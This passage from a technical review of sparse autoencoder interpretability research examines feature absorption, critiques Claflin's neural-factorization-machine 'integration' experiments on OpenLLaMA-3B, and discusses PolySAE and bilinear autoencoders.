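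Stored relationships could also cause splitting. A large SAE might split "coffee" into coffee as a drink and coffee in a company's name because the network stores something extra for the company. Splitting alone therefore can't show whether the network stores a relationship.

**Absorption** happens when a narrow entry replaces a broad one on inputs where both apply. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has the direction (0, 1), so the activation for a dog is (1, 1). An SAE with these two entries uses both to reconstruct a dog, with a total score of 2. If the dog entry instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the dog by itself with a score of 1.41. The encoder then subtracts the dog signal from the animal entry's score, so the animal entry is inactive for dogs but still active for cats.

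The second solution reconstructs everything equally well with fewer active entries, so training favours it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves this for a broad feature and a narrow feature that occurs only when the broad one does. As absorption increases, the sparsity penalty falls and the reconstruction stays perfect.

Absorption requires no stored relationship either. The activation for a dog is just the sum of the "animal" and "dog" features, and the only relevant fact is that every dog is an animal. But absorption can look like integration, because the "animal" entry activates differently when "dog" is present. It could also explain why Bolik and colleagues saw the SAE features for a noun become inactive as they added adjectives. A "yellow shovel" entry, for example, may have absorbed "shovel".

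### Rival explanations and their predictions

The table compares five explanations for what SAEs get wrong. They can all be true at once, for different parts of the error.

| Explanation | What should reduce the problem | What researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary is too small | More entries, or a narrower range of texts | Errors on rare concepts, mostly predictable by a linear map |
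| Absorption | A training method that protects broad entries | Broad entries silent where narrow ones are active, with little or no extra error |
| Features are curved or have several dimensions | More entries, or several active at once | Neighbouring entries that respond to neighbouring values |
| Training artefacts | Longer or different training with the same additive decoder | Different entries from different random starts, and errors even on purely additive data |
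| Interactions are missing | Product terms, more than an equal number of ordinary entries | Errors that grow with the product of two feature strengths |

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The dictionary-size explanation has held up well for the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. Because they covered fewer subjects, they had room for patterns that the general SAEs missed. Some of those patterns might have been combinations of concepts, such as a particular drug given for a particular disease, so the result doesn't rule out that the model stores relationships as ordinary features.

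Training artefacts account for a good deal of the damage SAEs do to the network's predictions. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) first trained SAEs as usual, to minimise squared error. For the last 25 million tokens, a small fraction of the usual training, he also trained them to preserve the network's predictions. This removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra prediction loss the SAEs caused. Other quick corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little, which suggests they all fixed the same fault.

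Karvonen's decoder remained additive throughout. The lower KL divergence of a model with interaction terms, such as Claflin's, could therefore come partly from correcting the same fault. Ruling this out would require comparing the model with an ordinary SAE that had the same extra training and training target.

The entries an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights and on how long it trains. When EleutherAI, a research group, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order but from different starting weights, only about 53 percent of their entries matched. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs on a small network trained for modular arithmetic reached their final reconstruction loss within 20 passes through the data, but their directions kept becoming more reproducible for over 1,000. Reconstruction error can therefore level off long before an SAE's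 entries are stable enough to interpret.

Artificial data give the clearest evidence that SAEs can leave large errors even when there are no relationships between features to miss. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who made activations by adding up features with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no interactions between them. The SAEs had 3,200 entries, enough for every feature, yet two common types explained only about 67 percent of the variance, and their entries closely matched just 3 of the true directions. Real activations are more structured than these random sums, so the figure doesn't carry over to language models, but the size of an error is still a poor guide to its cause.

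*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that reconstruction scores, like interpretability scores, often do not distinguish trained networks from random ones. The amount an SAE leaves out is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training stored relationships between features.

Shi and colleagues report a comparison of more than 200 SAEs in which larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but had more absorption, so better reconstruction evidently does not ensure better dictionary entries. The exception to this trend was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one.

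Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five types of SAE on curved features in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. Ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week formed smooth curves or surfaces in the activations. The SAEs spread each curve or surface over more entries than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some entries that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade.

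These SAEs all explained more than 85 percent of the variance, so curvature accounts for the fragmented entries better than for the error. Fragments of one curve can also be mistaken for related concepts. Bhalla and colleagues modelled which entries are active together and found strong dependencies among those covering the same curve. If a decoder with product terms multiplied two such entries, it might improve the reconstruction by describing the shape of a single feature.

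SAEs may miss interactions between features, but studies of SAE errors have produced little direct support for this. Shi and colleagues list rare features, dense structure, curved features, entries that never become active and penalties that shrink scores as contributors to the error, but they do not mention interactions. Engels and colleagues used only linear maps to predict the error, so they could not have distinguished a stored product from any other feature that the SAE had not learned. A direct test would have to check whether products of SAE features predict the error better than an equally large and equally well-trained set of ordinary entries.

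## The reconstruction experiments behind the claim

Claflin came close to running that test. He trained a model that multiplies pairs of SAE features and measured how much it improved on an ordinary SAE. His best version cut the reconstruction error by 41.3 percent and roughly halved how much the rebuilt activations worsened the network's predictions. But most of the improvement came from a part of the model that doesn't multiply features, and he reports no comparison with an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters.

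### Two ways to add interactions to an SAE

The experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. Claflin recorded activations from layer 16, near the middle of the network, while the model read passages of 50 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each activation has 3,200 numbers. He trained a TopK SAE with 50,000 entries and ran all the experiments on one graphics card, using 5 million tokens of text. This is very little data by the standards of the field. Bricken and colleagues had used 8 billion activations for a far smaller layer.

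To capture interactions, he used a neural factorization machine (NFM), a kind of model that engineers developed for recommender systems. These systems have to predict, for example, how young visitors to a sports website will respond to an advert for shoes, and the answer may depend on combinations of features that never occur in the training data. An NFM can still make a prediction for a new pair of features because it computes each combination from the two features' own short lists of numbers.

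In the sequential design, Claflin first trained the SAE, then trained the NFM to predict the SAE's error from the SAE's features. Adding the prediction to the SAE's output gives a corrected reconstruction. The NFM's prediction is the sum of a linear term, in which each feature contributes its own fixed direction, and a nonlinear term, which depends on products of features.

In the joint design, he trained everything at once to minimise a single squared error, with

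reconstruction = SAE output + linear term + nonlinear term

and 1,024 of the 50,000 entries active at a time. He expected that SAE entries would then be free to specialise, some in identity and others in integration, whereas the sequential design has to work with whatever entries the SAE has already learned.

### How the nonlinear term computes pairs

With 1,024 active entries there are 523,776 pairs, and computing each one separately would be slow. The NFM avoids this with a piece of school algebra. Since (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, subtracting the two squares from the square of the sum and halving the result leaves ab. The same trick works for any number of features:

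½[(Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σᵢ(vᵢfᵢ)²] = Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢfⱼ(vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its list of numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists position by position. The squares on the left also work position by position. Computing the left side takes only one pass through the active features, even though it equals the sum over all pairs on the right.

Suppose the lists are v₁ = (1, 2) and v₂ = (3, −1), and the features have strengths 2 and 1. Multiplying each list by its feature's strength gives (2, 4) and (3, −1), which add up to (5, 3). Squaring each number in the sum gives (25, 9), and the sum of the squares is (4, 16) + (9, 1) = (13, 17). The difference is (12, −8), and half of that is (6, −4). Computing the pair directly gives the same answer, 2 × 1 × (1 × 3, 2 × −1) = (6, −4).

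Claflin's printed formula lacks the outer bracket, so the ½ applies only to the square of the sum. It would give (−0.5, −12.5) in the example, and (−2, −8) when only the first feature is active and there is no pair. This is probably a slip in the text, because the bracketed formula is the standard one. If the code contained the same slip, the nonlinear term would partly describe how single features behave at different strengths, and its gains would not come purely from combinations of features.

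The real model adds up the pairs to get 300 results, one for each position in the lists. A small network with a ReLU then turns these results into a correction to the activation. The ReLU can mix the pairs further, so the nonlinear term may also capture combinations of three or more features. Claflin notes that the design does not separate combinations of different sizes.

### Why the linear term is not evidence of integration

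Claflin tested the sequential design with the SAE limited to its 250 strongest entries. On text held back from training, the NFM reduced the error by 23.4 percent, from 0.3672 to 0.2811. The reduction on the training text was almost the same, 23.2 percent, so the NFM had not simply memorised its training data.

He credits the linear term with 95.5 percent of the correction and the nonlinear term with 4.5 percent. These shares compare the sizes of the two outputs, 0.2773 and 0.0130, rather than how much error each one removed. They are a rough guide at best, because a larger correction doesn't necessarily remove more error. Still, the linear term's output is so much larger that the argument for integration depends heavily on what that term does.

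According to Claflin's formula, the linear term works just as an SAE's decoder does, with a second set of directions. If both use the same SAE features, their sum is

(b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ) + (c + Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ) = (b + c) + Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢ + wᵢ)

where the d's are the decoder's directions, the w's are the linear term's, and b and c are constants. The right side is just another SAE decoder. If the coffee entry has the direction (0, 1, 0) in the decoder and (0, 0, 0.2) in the linear term, it contributes (0, 1, 0.2) for each unit of strength, whether or not "star" is active. One feature's contribution never depends on another, so the linear term's success is fully compatible with the sparse coding picture.

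The model's size supports this reading. The joint model has 496 million parameters, and the following breakdown, which is not Claflin's own, reproduces that total:

- SAE encoder: 50,000 × 3,200 = 160 million
- SAE decoder: 50,000 × 3,200 = 160 million
- Linear term: 50,000 × 3,200 = 160 million
- Lists for the nonlinear term: 50,000 × 300 = 15 million
- Small network after the lists: about 1 million

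So the linear term has the same shape as a decoder, with one direction of 3,200 numbers for each SAE entry. It makes up 32.3 percent of the total parameters, the share Claflin gives for all the integration components together. By this count, the integration components amount to a second decoder. Claflin instead argues that so large a gain from a third of the parameters shows that relationships need a fundamentally different kind of representation from identity features.

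The parameter count cannot show whether the linear term uses feature scores from before or after the TopK step. If it used all 50,000 scores from before that step, it would not be equivalent to a sparse decoder. It could reconstruct activations better, in principle almost perfectly, by using information that the SAE had discarded. The gain would be evidence against sparsity at most, since the term would still not multiply features together.

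If the linear term reads the same sparse features, its success in the sequential design means that the SAE's decoder was not the best linear decoder for those features. The best linear decoder leaves errors that have no linear relationship with its inputs, so a second linear term could not reduce them. The limit of 250 entries is a likely cause, because a decoder trained with more active entries will make systematic errors when most of them are removed.

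For example, let "hospital" have the direction (1, 0) and "doctor" the direction (0, 1). Suppose that whenever "hospital" is active at strength 2, "doctor" is active at strength 1 half the time, but the limit always removes "doctor" because it is weaker. The SAE then reconstructs every such activation as (2, 0), with an average squared error of 0.5. A linear term can learn to add 0.5 of "doctor" whenever "hospital" is active, which changes the reconstruction to (2, 0.5). This halves the average squared error to 0.25, although the only relationship between the two features is co-occurrence.

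### The gain from joint training

The joint model had a reconstruction error of 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE. Without its nonlinear term, the joint model could represent only what an ordinary SAE with the same number of total and active entries can. An ordinary SAE could therefore have achieved any part of the improvement that comes from the linear term, and that part reflects how well the two models learned.

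Having two decoders could speed up learning. Both multiply the same features and add to the same output, so they receive the same gradient, the quantity that determines how each weight changes during training. Claflin's training method, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so each decoder takes a full-sized step and their sum moves twice as far as a single decoder would, much as if the decoder's learning rate had been doubled. This could make a considerable difference because one pass through the training text, in batches of 64 passages, takes only about 1,400 updates.

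Claflin compares the 41.3 percent gain from joint training with the 23.4 percent gain from the sequential design, and concludes that a model should learn identity and integration together. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the two percentages have different baselines. The sequential gain is measured against an SAE with an error of 0.3672 and 250 active entries, and the joint gain against an SAE with an error of 0.275.

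Claflin also reports that his first-stage SAE had a loss of 0.136 and explained 86.4 percent of the variance. If that loss is comparable with the joint model's 0.162, an ordinary SAE reconstructed the activations better than the model with interactions.

The figures may not be comparable, though. The loss of 0.136 is evidently a fraction of the total variance, since it and 0.864 add up to 1, but Claflin does not state the scale of the other errors. He also does not give the number of active entries behind the 0.136, which strongly affects an SAE's error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that models are easier to compare when this number is fixed. The figures therefore don't establish that the ordinary SAE performed better. If the scales do match, the three SAE errors range from 0.136 to 0.367, a spread about twice the largest improvement from an NFM, so the choice of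 baseline would matter more than adding interactions.

### What the nonlinear term adds

The nonlinear term is the only part of the model that could be evidence for product terms in the activation. Claflin measured its effect by putting reconstructions made with each term alone, and with both, back into the language model. He used KL divergence and, for the joint design, cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the language model predicts the actual next token. The table shows the percentage improvements.

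| Measure | Linear term alone | Nonlinear term alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, sequential design | 29.8 | 0.9 | 29.8 |
| KL divergence, joint design | 50.9 | 8.6 | 51.9 |
| Cross-entropy loss, joint design | 25.7 | 4.2 | 26.2 |

In the sequential design, adding the nonlinear term to the linear one made no difference to the first decimal place. In the joint design it improved KL divergence by 1 percentage point and cross-entropy by half a point. Nearly nine-tenths of what the nonlinear term could do alone, the linear term did as well. (The abstract gives the combined KL improvement as 51.6 percent instead of 51.9.)

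The abstract also reports "16.5% standalone improvements" from nonlinear components with 3 percent of the parameters. This figure appears to be 8.6 divided by 51.9, the nonlinear term's solo improvement as a share of the combined improvement. It is easy to misread as a 16.5 percent reduction in error. When added to the linear term, the nonlinear term contributes 1.0 of the 51.9, or about 2 percent, which is not especially efficient for 3 percent of the parameters.

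When two components overlap, whichever is credited second gets less, and neither order is wrong in general. But the experiment is meant to test whether activations contain something that an additive decoder misses, so the additive part has to be credited first, and the relevant figure is the extra 1 point.

Claflin's significance tests do not make this figure more secure. He finds a highly significant result for each component, but with 3.2 million measurements in the joint design and 17.8 million in the sequential one, even a negligible effect would be significant. The tests also don't account for variation between training runs. An SAE trained from different random starting weights might give a figure that differs by a point or more, and he reports no repeated runs.

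The KL results for the sequential design use Gurnee's comparison with random changes of the same size. The SAE's errors did 2.99 times as much damage as the random changes, and the NFM lowered the ratio to 2.1. More than half of the excess damage remained, and the linear term accounts for all of the reported reduction, though Claflin calls his results a direct solution to the problem Gurnee found. Karvonen's experiments had already shown that quick corrections to an additive SAE can remove much of the damage.

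Even a clear gain from the nonlinear term would not prove that the network stores products, because product terms can also correct mistakes made by the SAE's encoder. Suppose two features have the overlapping directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each has strength 0 or 1. The network only adds them, so the activation is (1.6, 0.8) when both are present. Suppose also that the encoder scores each feature by how far the activation extends along its direction, and discards scores below 0.7.

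When only one feature is present, its score is 1 and the other feature's score is 0.6. The encoder discards the 0.6, so the reconstruction is perfect. When both are present, the overlap raises both scores to 1.6, and the SAE reconstructs the activation as (2.56, 1.28), which is 60 percent too long. No linear decoder can remove this error completely, but a term that multiplies the two scores can. Because the error occurs only when the two features are active together, a researcher might mistake it for evidence of a stored interaction, even though the activation is just the sum of the two features.

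However, Claflin's experiment may have underestimated the nonlinear term. The nonlinear weights averaged only 0.022 by the end of training, compared with 0.347 for the linear term. Multiplying small weights together gives even smaller products and small gradients, which can slow learning. A longer run or a different starting point might have found more interactions. The extra point is therefore weak evidence for stored products, but not strong evidence against them.

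### Two groups of SAE entries

Claflin also looked for signs of specialisation in the joint model by measuring each entry's squared norm (the squared length of its weight vector). The squared norms formed a single group averaging 0.395 in an ordinary SAE, but two groups averaging about 0.05 and 0.37 in the joint model. The entries with small norms had relatively more of their weight in the linear and nonlinear terms, and he concludes that the network naturally separates integration from identity when the architecture allows it.

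The language model never changed during these experiments. The two groups are a property of the tool that Claflin trained to describe the model's activations. They would support his hypothesis only if the tool had to divide its entries this way to fit the activations well.

If the linear term reads the same sparse features as the decoder, the two can split an entry's direction between them in different ways. Suppose the best direction for an entry is (1, 0). The decoder could supply (0.2, 0) and the linear term (0.8, 0), or they could supply (0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0). The entry contributes the same vector to the reconstruction either way, but its squared norm in the decoder is 0.04 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. These values happen to be close to the averages of Claflin's two groups. Testing whether the difference between the groups is meaningful would require adding each entry's two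 directions together and measuring the length of the sum.

Training also seems unlikely to have made the decoder and the linear term specialise. They receive the same gradient, so if they have the same training settings and no extra constraints, they change by the same amount at every update. Any difference between them would then come from their random starting weights. It is unclear what produced two distinct groups, but specialisation between these two terms is an unlikely explanation.

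As further evidence, Claflin reports a correlation of −0.987 between an entry's squared norm and its contribution to the integration terms, and a correlation of +0.987 between its squared norm and its direct contribution to the reconstruction. The contributions are shares of the entry's total weight:

| Entries | Direct | Linear term | Nonlinear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm below 0.2 | 17.2% | 33.1% | 49.7% |
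| Squared norm above 0.2 | 28.7% | 29.0% | 42.3% |

Each row adds up to 100 percent, so an entry with a direct share of 17.2 percent must have an integration share of 82.8 percent. Anything that correlates with one share, even a column of random numbers, must therefore have a correlation of the same size and opposite sign with the other. The two correlations are one finding because each can be calculated from the other.

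That one finding may also largely follow from how the direct share is calculated. An entry with larger direct weights tends to have both a larger squared norm and a larger direct share. Suppose two entries have the same total integration weight of 3, but one has a direct weight of 0.6 and the other 1.2. Their direct shares are 17 and 29 percent, almost the same as in the table. Entries with small norms could therefore appear to specialise in integration only because their direct weights are smaller.

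Weight size is a poor measure of contribution. In the table, the nonlinear term has about 60 percent of the integration weight. Elsewhere, Claflin calculates its share of the NFM's weight as 6 percent, also from average absolute weights. Neither figure fits well with the nonlinear term's effect on the model's predictions.

The abstract for Claflin's January 2026 conference talk described the entries that contribute to integration as "orthogonal features", but the published paper describes them as having low squared norms. These properties are different because orthogonality depends on the angle between two vectors, while squared norm depends only on the length of one.

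### Claflin's interpretation and the missing controls

Claflin's sense of "integration" is broader than the one in this criticism. He counts the linear term as integration because it combines many SAE features into one correction, and a weighted sum does combine them in the everyday sense. But a linear term cannot express his own example, in which surprise has opposite effects on a birthday and a diagnosis.

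Claflin acknowledges that the nonlinear term adds little. In the 2026 version of the paper, he writes that its gains are "largely overlapped by the linear integration gains", a remark missing from the 2025 version, and suggests that most of the computation on features may be of a lower order. He also says the balance between linear and nonlinear terms could be an artefact of the small scale, and calls for tests on larger models, other models and other layers. He expects the cost of training an NFM to grow faster than the number of features, which would make larger experiments expensive.

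Claflin's most relevant control was a second SAE trained directly on the first SAE's errors. He reports that it showed "no added significant reconstruction loss" compared with the NFM. This could mean that the second SAE corrected the errors about as well as the NFM did, in which case ordinary entries are enough, or that it brought no significant improvement, which would favour the NFM. He gives no figures to settle which he meant.

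The simplest way to test the linear term would be to keep the SAE's features fixed, including the limit of 250, and fit the best linear decoder for them. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) similarly defines the information a linear encoder loses as the lowest error that any linear decoder can achieve from its output. If this decoder reduced the error from 0.3672 to about 0.28, integration would not be needed to explain the sequential result. Any further improvement from the NFM would have to come from its nonlinear term.

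For the joint design, the equivalent is to retrain the model without the nonlinear term. Removing a term after training, as in the comparison above, is less informative because the remaining parts were trained to work with it. Training an ordinary SAE with double the decoder learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from faster learning.

A comparison with a larger SAE should match the number of parameters. Each ordinary entry has 3,200 parameters in the encoder and 3,200 in the decoder, so an SAE with 496 million parameters would have about 77,500 entries instead of 50,000. The nonlinear term alone has about 16 million parameters, enough for 2,500 ordinary entries. If those 2,500 entries improved the predictions by more than 1 percentage point, there would be little reason to prefer the products. Both models should also have the same number of active entries and amount of training.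 Several runs of each would show whether a 1-point difference is meaningful.

A further check would be to train Claflin's model on artificial activations, made by adding up features with known directions and leaving out all interactions. Any gain from the nonlinear term would then show how much improvement to expect from correcting the encoder's mistakes. Only a larger gain on real activations would point to stored products.

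As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Claflin's experiments or a detailed reply to them. Other researchers have independently studied interactions between SAE features. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) kept or removed different sets of SAE features and measured how the language model's behaviour changed. They then tested how well the effects of single features predicted the effect of a whole set.

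Ma and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In each case, simple addition worked better for SAE features than for arbitrary axes through the same part of activation space, so the additive picture is at least partly right. Including pairwise interactions still improved the ranking of new feature combinations in all 18. These results give better support than Claflin's reconstructions do for the claim that interactions between features matter to a model's behaviour. But they don't show that the activation stores those interactions, because later layers could produce them.

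## Evidence from polynomial and bilinear autoencoders

PolySAE, the autoencoder behind the star and coffee example, tests product terms more cleanly than Claflin's model did. Koromilas and colleagues trained it on activations from four language models, using up to 500 million tokens for each, about 100 times as many as Claflin. The product terms did not consistently improve reconstruction, but PolySAE's entries picked out familiar categories of text better than those of ordinary SAEs. Bilinear autoencoders, a related family, multiply the numbers of the activation itself. Researchers have used them to find features that spread over several dimensions, and such features can make products useful even where no two concepts combine.

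### How PolySAE multiplies features

PolySAE keeps an ordinary SAE's encoder, so each entry still responds to a single direction in activation space. Only the decoder changes. It computes

x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, y₁ is the usual sum of directions, y₂ contains products of two scores and y₃ products of three. Training sets the coefficients λ₂ and λ₃.

Like Claflin's model, PolySAE gives every entry a list of numbers instead of storing a direction for each of the 134 million or so pairs. Each position in the list belongs to a shared channel, and for GPT-2 Small the decoder works in three steps:

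1. It multiplies each active entry's list by that entry's score and adds up the lists, which gives one total per channel.
2. It squares the first 64 totals for y₂ and cubes them for y₃.
3. It multiplies each result by an output direction for that channel and adds everything together.

The linear part, y₁, uses all 768 totals as they are. The larger models have 128 channels for the products.

Suppose there is only one product channel, on which star and coffee each have the number 0.5, and the channel's square goes to the third position of the activation with λ₂ = 1. With star at strength 2 and coffee at strength 4, the channel's total is 1 + 2 = 3 and its square is 9, so the decoder produces (2, 4, 9). With star alone it produces (2, 0, 1), and with coffee alone (0, 4, 4). Adding star therefore changes the activation by (2, 0, 1) in a text without coffee and by (2, 0, 5) in a text with coffee.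 In an ordinary SAE the two changes would be identical.

Only 4 of the 9 comes from the pair. The other 5 is the sum of the squares of each feature's own contribution, 1 for star and 4 for coffee. The formula behind Claflin's nonlinear term subtracts these squares, but PolySAE keeps them. Its quadratic term can therefore describe how the activation changes nonlinearly as a single feature gets stronger, which doesn't involve combining concepts.

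All four models have as many shared channels as numbers in the activation, so a square matrix turns the channel totals into y₁. Almost every square matrix can be inverted, so y₁ determines the totals and therefore the products. For example, a single "café" entry with direction (0.4, 0.8, 0) and strength 5 would give the same linear sum as star and coffee, (2, 4, 0). The decoder would then have to add the same 9, although only one entry was active.

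Koromilas and colleagues say that PolySAE directly models interactions between learned features. But by this argument, it is closer to an ordinary SAE whose output passes through a smooth nonlinear function. That function can still represent "Starbucks", as long as no other set of dictionary entries adds up to the same vector.

### Why the reconstruction results matter

PolySAE can reproduce any ordinary SAE decoder by setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero. A perfectly trained PolySAE would therefore reconstruct its training data at least as well as an ordinary SAE with the same number of entries, and better if the products captured something real.

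Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model they trained three pairs, one each with TopK, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. PolySAE's error on new text was lower in three of the 12 pairs, all of them Matryoshka, the same to two decimal places in two, and higher in seven. Excluding Pythia-410M, whose errors are too small for two decimal places to be informative, the errors differed by at most about 6 percent in either direction.

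Claflin, by contrast, reported a 41.3 percent reduction. He used a different language model, so PolySAE is not a replication. But one would expect this difference if his gain came mainly from his second linear decoder and short training, because PolySAE has only one linear term and was trained on far more data. If products of feature strengths made up a large part of activations, PolySAE's 64 or 128 channels should have captured at least some of them.

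PolySAE might still have missed interactions that don't fit its shared channels. Koromilas and colleagues tried more than 64 channels on GPT-2 Small and found no further improvement. They take this as a sign that a few channels capture most of the interaction structure. However, the first 64 did not clearly improve reconstruction either, so there may have been little interaction structure to capture.

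The size of the learned coefficients could have helped here, but Koromilas and colleagues report only the starting values, −0.5 for λ₂ and 0.5 for λ₃. Even the final values would be hard to interpret, because halving λ₂ and doubling the length of the output directions leaves the decoder unchanged. Retraining without the product terms would be more informative, as it would for Claflin's model.

The PolySAE paper also reports no results for an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters, but this omission matters less than it did for Claflin's model. On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE adds about 688,000 parameters (2.7 percent) to an SAE of 25 million, and only about 98,000 of them belong to the product terms. An ordinary SAE could use all 688,000 to add about 450 entries to its dictionary of 16,384, which would probably make little difference.

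### Better entries for familiar categories

PolySAE's clearest advantage is in probing. Koromilas and colleagues used six classification tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography or the topic of a news story. For each category, they chose the entry whose average score differed most between texts in the category and texts outside it, then trained a simple classifier on that one score. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to the category) with recall (the share of the category's texts that are flagged). A perfect classifier scores 100.

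The table shows their results averaged over the three kinds of SAE. The last column combines these results with those for classifiers that use five entries instead of one.

| Model | F1, ordinary SAE | F1, PolySAE | Lead with one entry | Lead with five entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
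| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

When the classifier can use only one entry, the average lead is about 8 points. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, most of the lead disappears when the classifier can use five entries, so the ordinary SAE had much of the same information for those models but spread it over more entries. The lead is smallest on the largest model, although the four models differ in other ways. Koromilas and colleagues tested no models above about 2 billion parameters.

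The PolySAE paper attributes the improvement to the product terms. An ordinary SAE may need several entries for a concept that looks slightly different in each context. If product terms handle the effects of context, one entry can cover the whole concept. This is plausible, and it would make PolySAE a better tool for finding concepts whether or not the network stores any products.

However, the probe uses only the scores from the ordinary encoder, not the product terms. The choice of directions has improved, but the product terms may not be the cause, because PolySAE also trains its linear decoder differently, as two matrices multiplied together, one of which has perpendicular columns. Training the same decoder with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero would separate the effect of this change from the effect of the product terms.

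The pattern of gains across tasks gives some reason to doubt that PolySAE succeeds by capturing combined meanings. The largest average gain, about 16 points, was in distinguishing the languages of European Parliament proceedings, which hardly requires combining concepts. Judging whether an Amazon review is positive often does ("not good", "surprisingly cheap"), but the gain there was about 5 points, and on Gemma-2-2B PolySAE did worse than the ordinary SAE with TopK and BatchTopK, by 7 and 15 points. This pattern doesn't refute the explanation of Koromilas and colleagues, since the gains need not depend on how much combining a task involves if the products only tidy up the other entries.

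PolySAE also separated the categories more widely. Koromilas and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the scores inside and outside a category, which is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. It was generally 2 to 10 times larger for PolySAE. Unlike F1, however, this distance depends on the scale of the scores. If an SAE doubles all its scores and halves all its decoder directions, its reconstructions stay the same but the distance doubles. The comparison is therefore informative only if the two kinds of autoencoder have scores on a common scale.

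### Interactions and co-occurrence

If integration differs from co-occurrence, as Claflin argues, the strength of an interaction should not just follow how often the pair occurs together. Koromilas and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small. They calculated the interaction strength of each pair of entries from the decoder's weights and counted how often both were active in a million web texts. The correlation was only 0.06. By comparison, the covariance of each pair of entries in an ordinary SAE had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

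The 0.82 is almost guaranteed. For two features that are either 0 or 1, covariance is the share of tokens on which both are active, minus the share expected by chance. If each is active on 1 percent of tokens and both on 0.5 percent, the covariance is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049, which is almost equal to the co-occurrence rate. The comparison is therefore between a measure of co-occurrence and a property of the decoder's weights.

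The correlation of 0.06 shows that PolySAE's interaction weights do not simply record how often pairs of entries occur together, but meaningless weights would also have a correlation near zero. Comparing the trained weights with random ones could show whether they are meaningful, as could checking whether the strongest interactions reduce the error on texts where both entries are active. A pair that never occurs can have a large interaction weight but contributes nothing.

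The evidence for meaningful interactions thus consists mostly of selected examples, some of them quite persuasive. For the word "administrators", PolySAE combined an entry for "-ers" and "workers" with one for "administration", while the ordinary SAE had only a general entry for "members" and "-ers". In "weight train", PolySAE combined an entry for diet and fitness with one that responded to both "train" and "rail", so the context could determine which sense of "train" was meant.

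Other examples show little composition. In the second example, the ordinary SAE already had an entry for "training" and "train", which fits the sentence without any product. One three-way interaction joined "Army", "Israel" and "IDF" on the word "IDF", but the "IDF" entry already stood for the Israeli army, so it is unclear what the other two added.

### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder introduces products at the start instead of in the decoder. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, used units that each measure how far an activation extends along two directions and multiply the results. The autoencoder then rebuilds xxᵀ, a table containing the product of every pair of numbers in the activation, instead of the activation x. For x = (2, 3), the table is

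| | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 6 |
| **3** | 6 | 9 |

An activation with 1,024 numbers has a table of about a million entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing out the table by rearranging the formula for the error so that it uses only the units' outputs, the overlaps between units and the length of x. Training therefore takes little compute, and their basic version took about 10 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

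Koromilas and colleagues consider this the closest relative of PolySAE, with the difference that it multiplies neurons where PolySAE multiplies learned features. For the question of stored relationships, the difference is crucial, because xxᵀ contains products whatever the network does. Suppose that the activation is a plain sum of two features, x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂. Then

xxᵀ = f₁²d₁d₁ᵀ + f₂²d₂d₂ᵀ + f₁f₂(d₁d₂ᵀ + d₂d₁ᵀ)

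The last term depends on the product of the two strengths, although the network only added them. With 32 active features, there would be 496 such terms, one for each pair. A unit that captures one of them represents something in the table rather than a product stored in the activation.

The table also loses the overall sign of the activations. For example, (2, 3) and (−2, −3) have the same table because (−2) × (−3) = 2 × 3, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish a feature direction from its opposite.

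Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, distinguish three hypotheses about the units needed to rebuild the table:

- On the **atomic** hypothesis, each unit is the square of how far x extends along one direction. It measures the strength of that direction and ignores the sign.
- On the **composite** hypothesis, each unit is a weighted sum of a few such squares. In their experiments, a unit combined about 16 of them on average.
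- On the **quadratic** hypothesis, a unit can be any sum of products of pairs of activation numbers.

Composite units are useful for features with several dimensions. For example, if the twelve months form a ring of radius 1 in a plane, the squares of each month's two coordinates in that plane sum to 1. A single composite unit can therefore detect "month", and its two directions identify the plane. The position within the plane shows which month it is.

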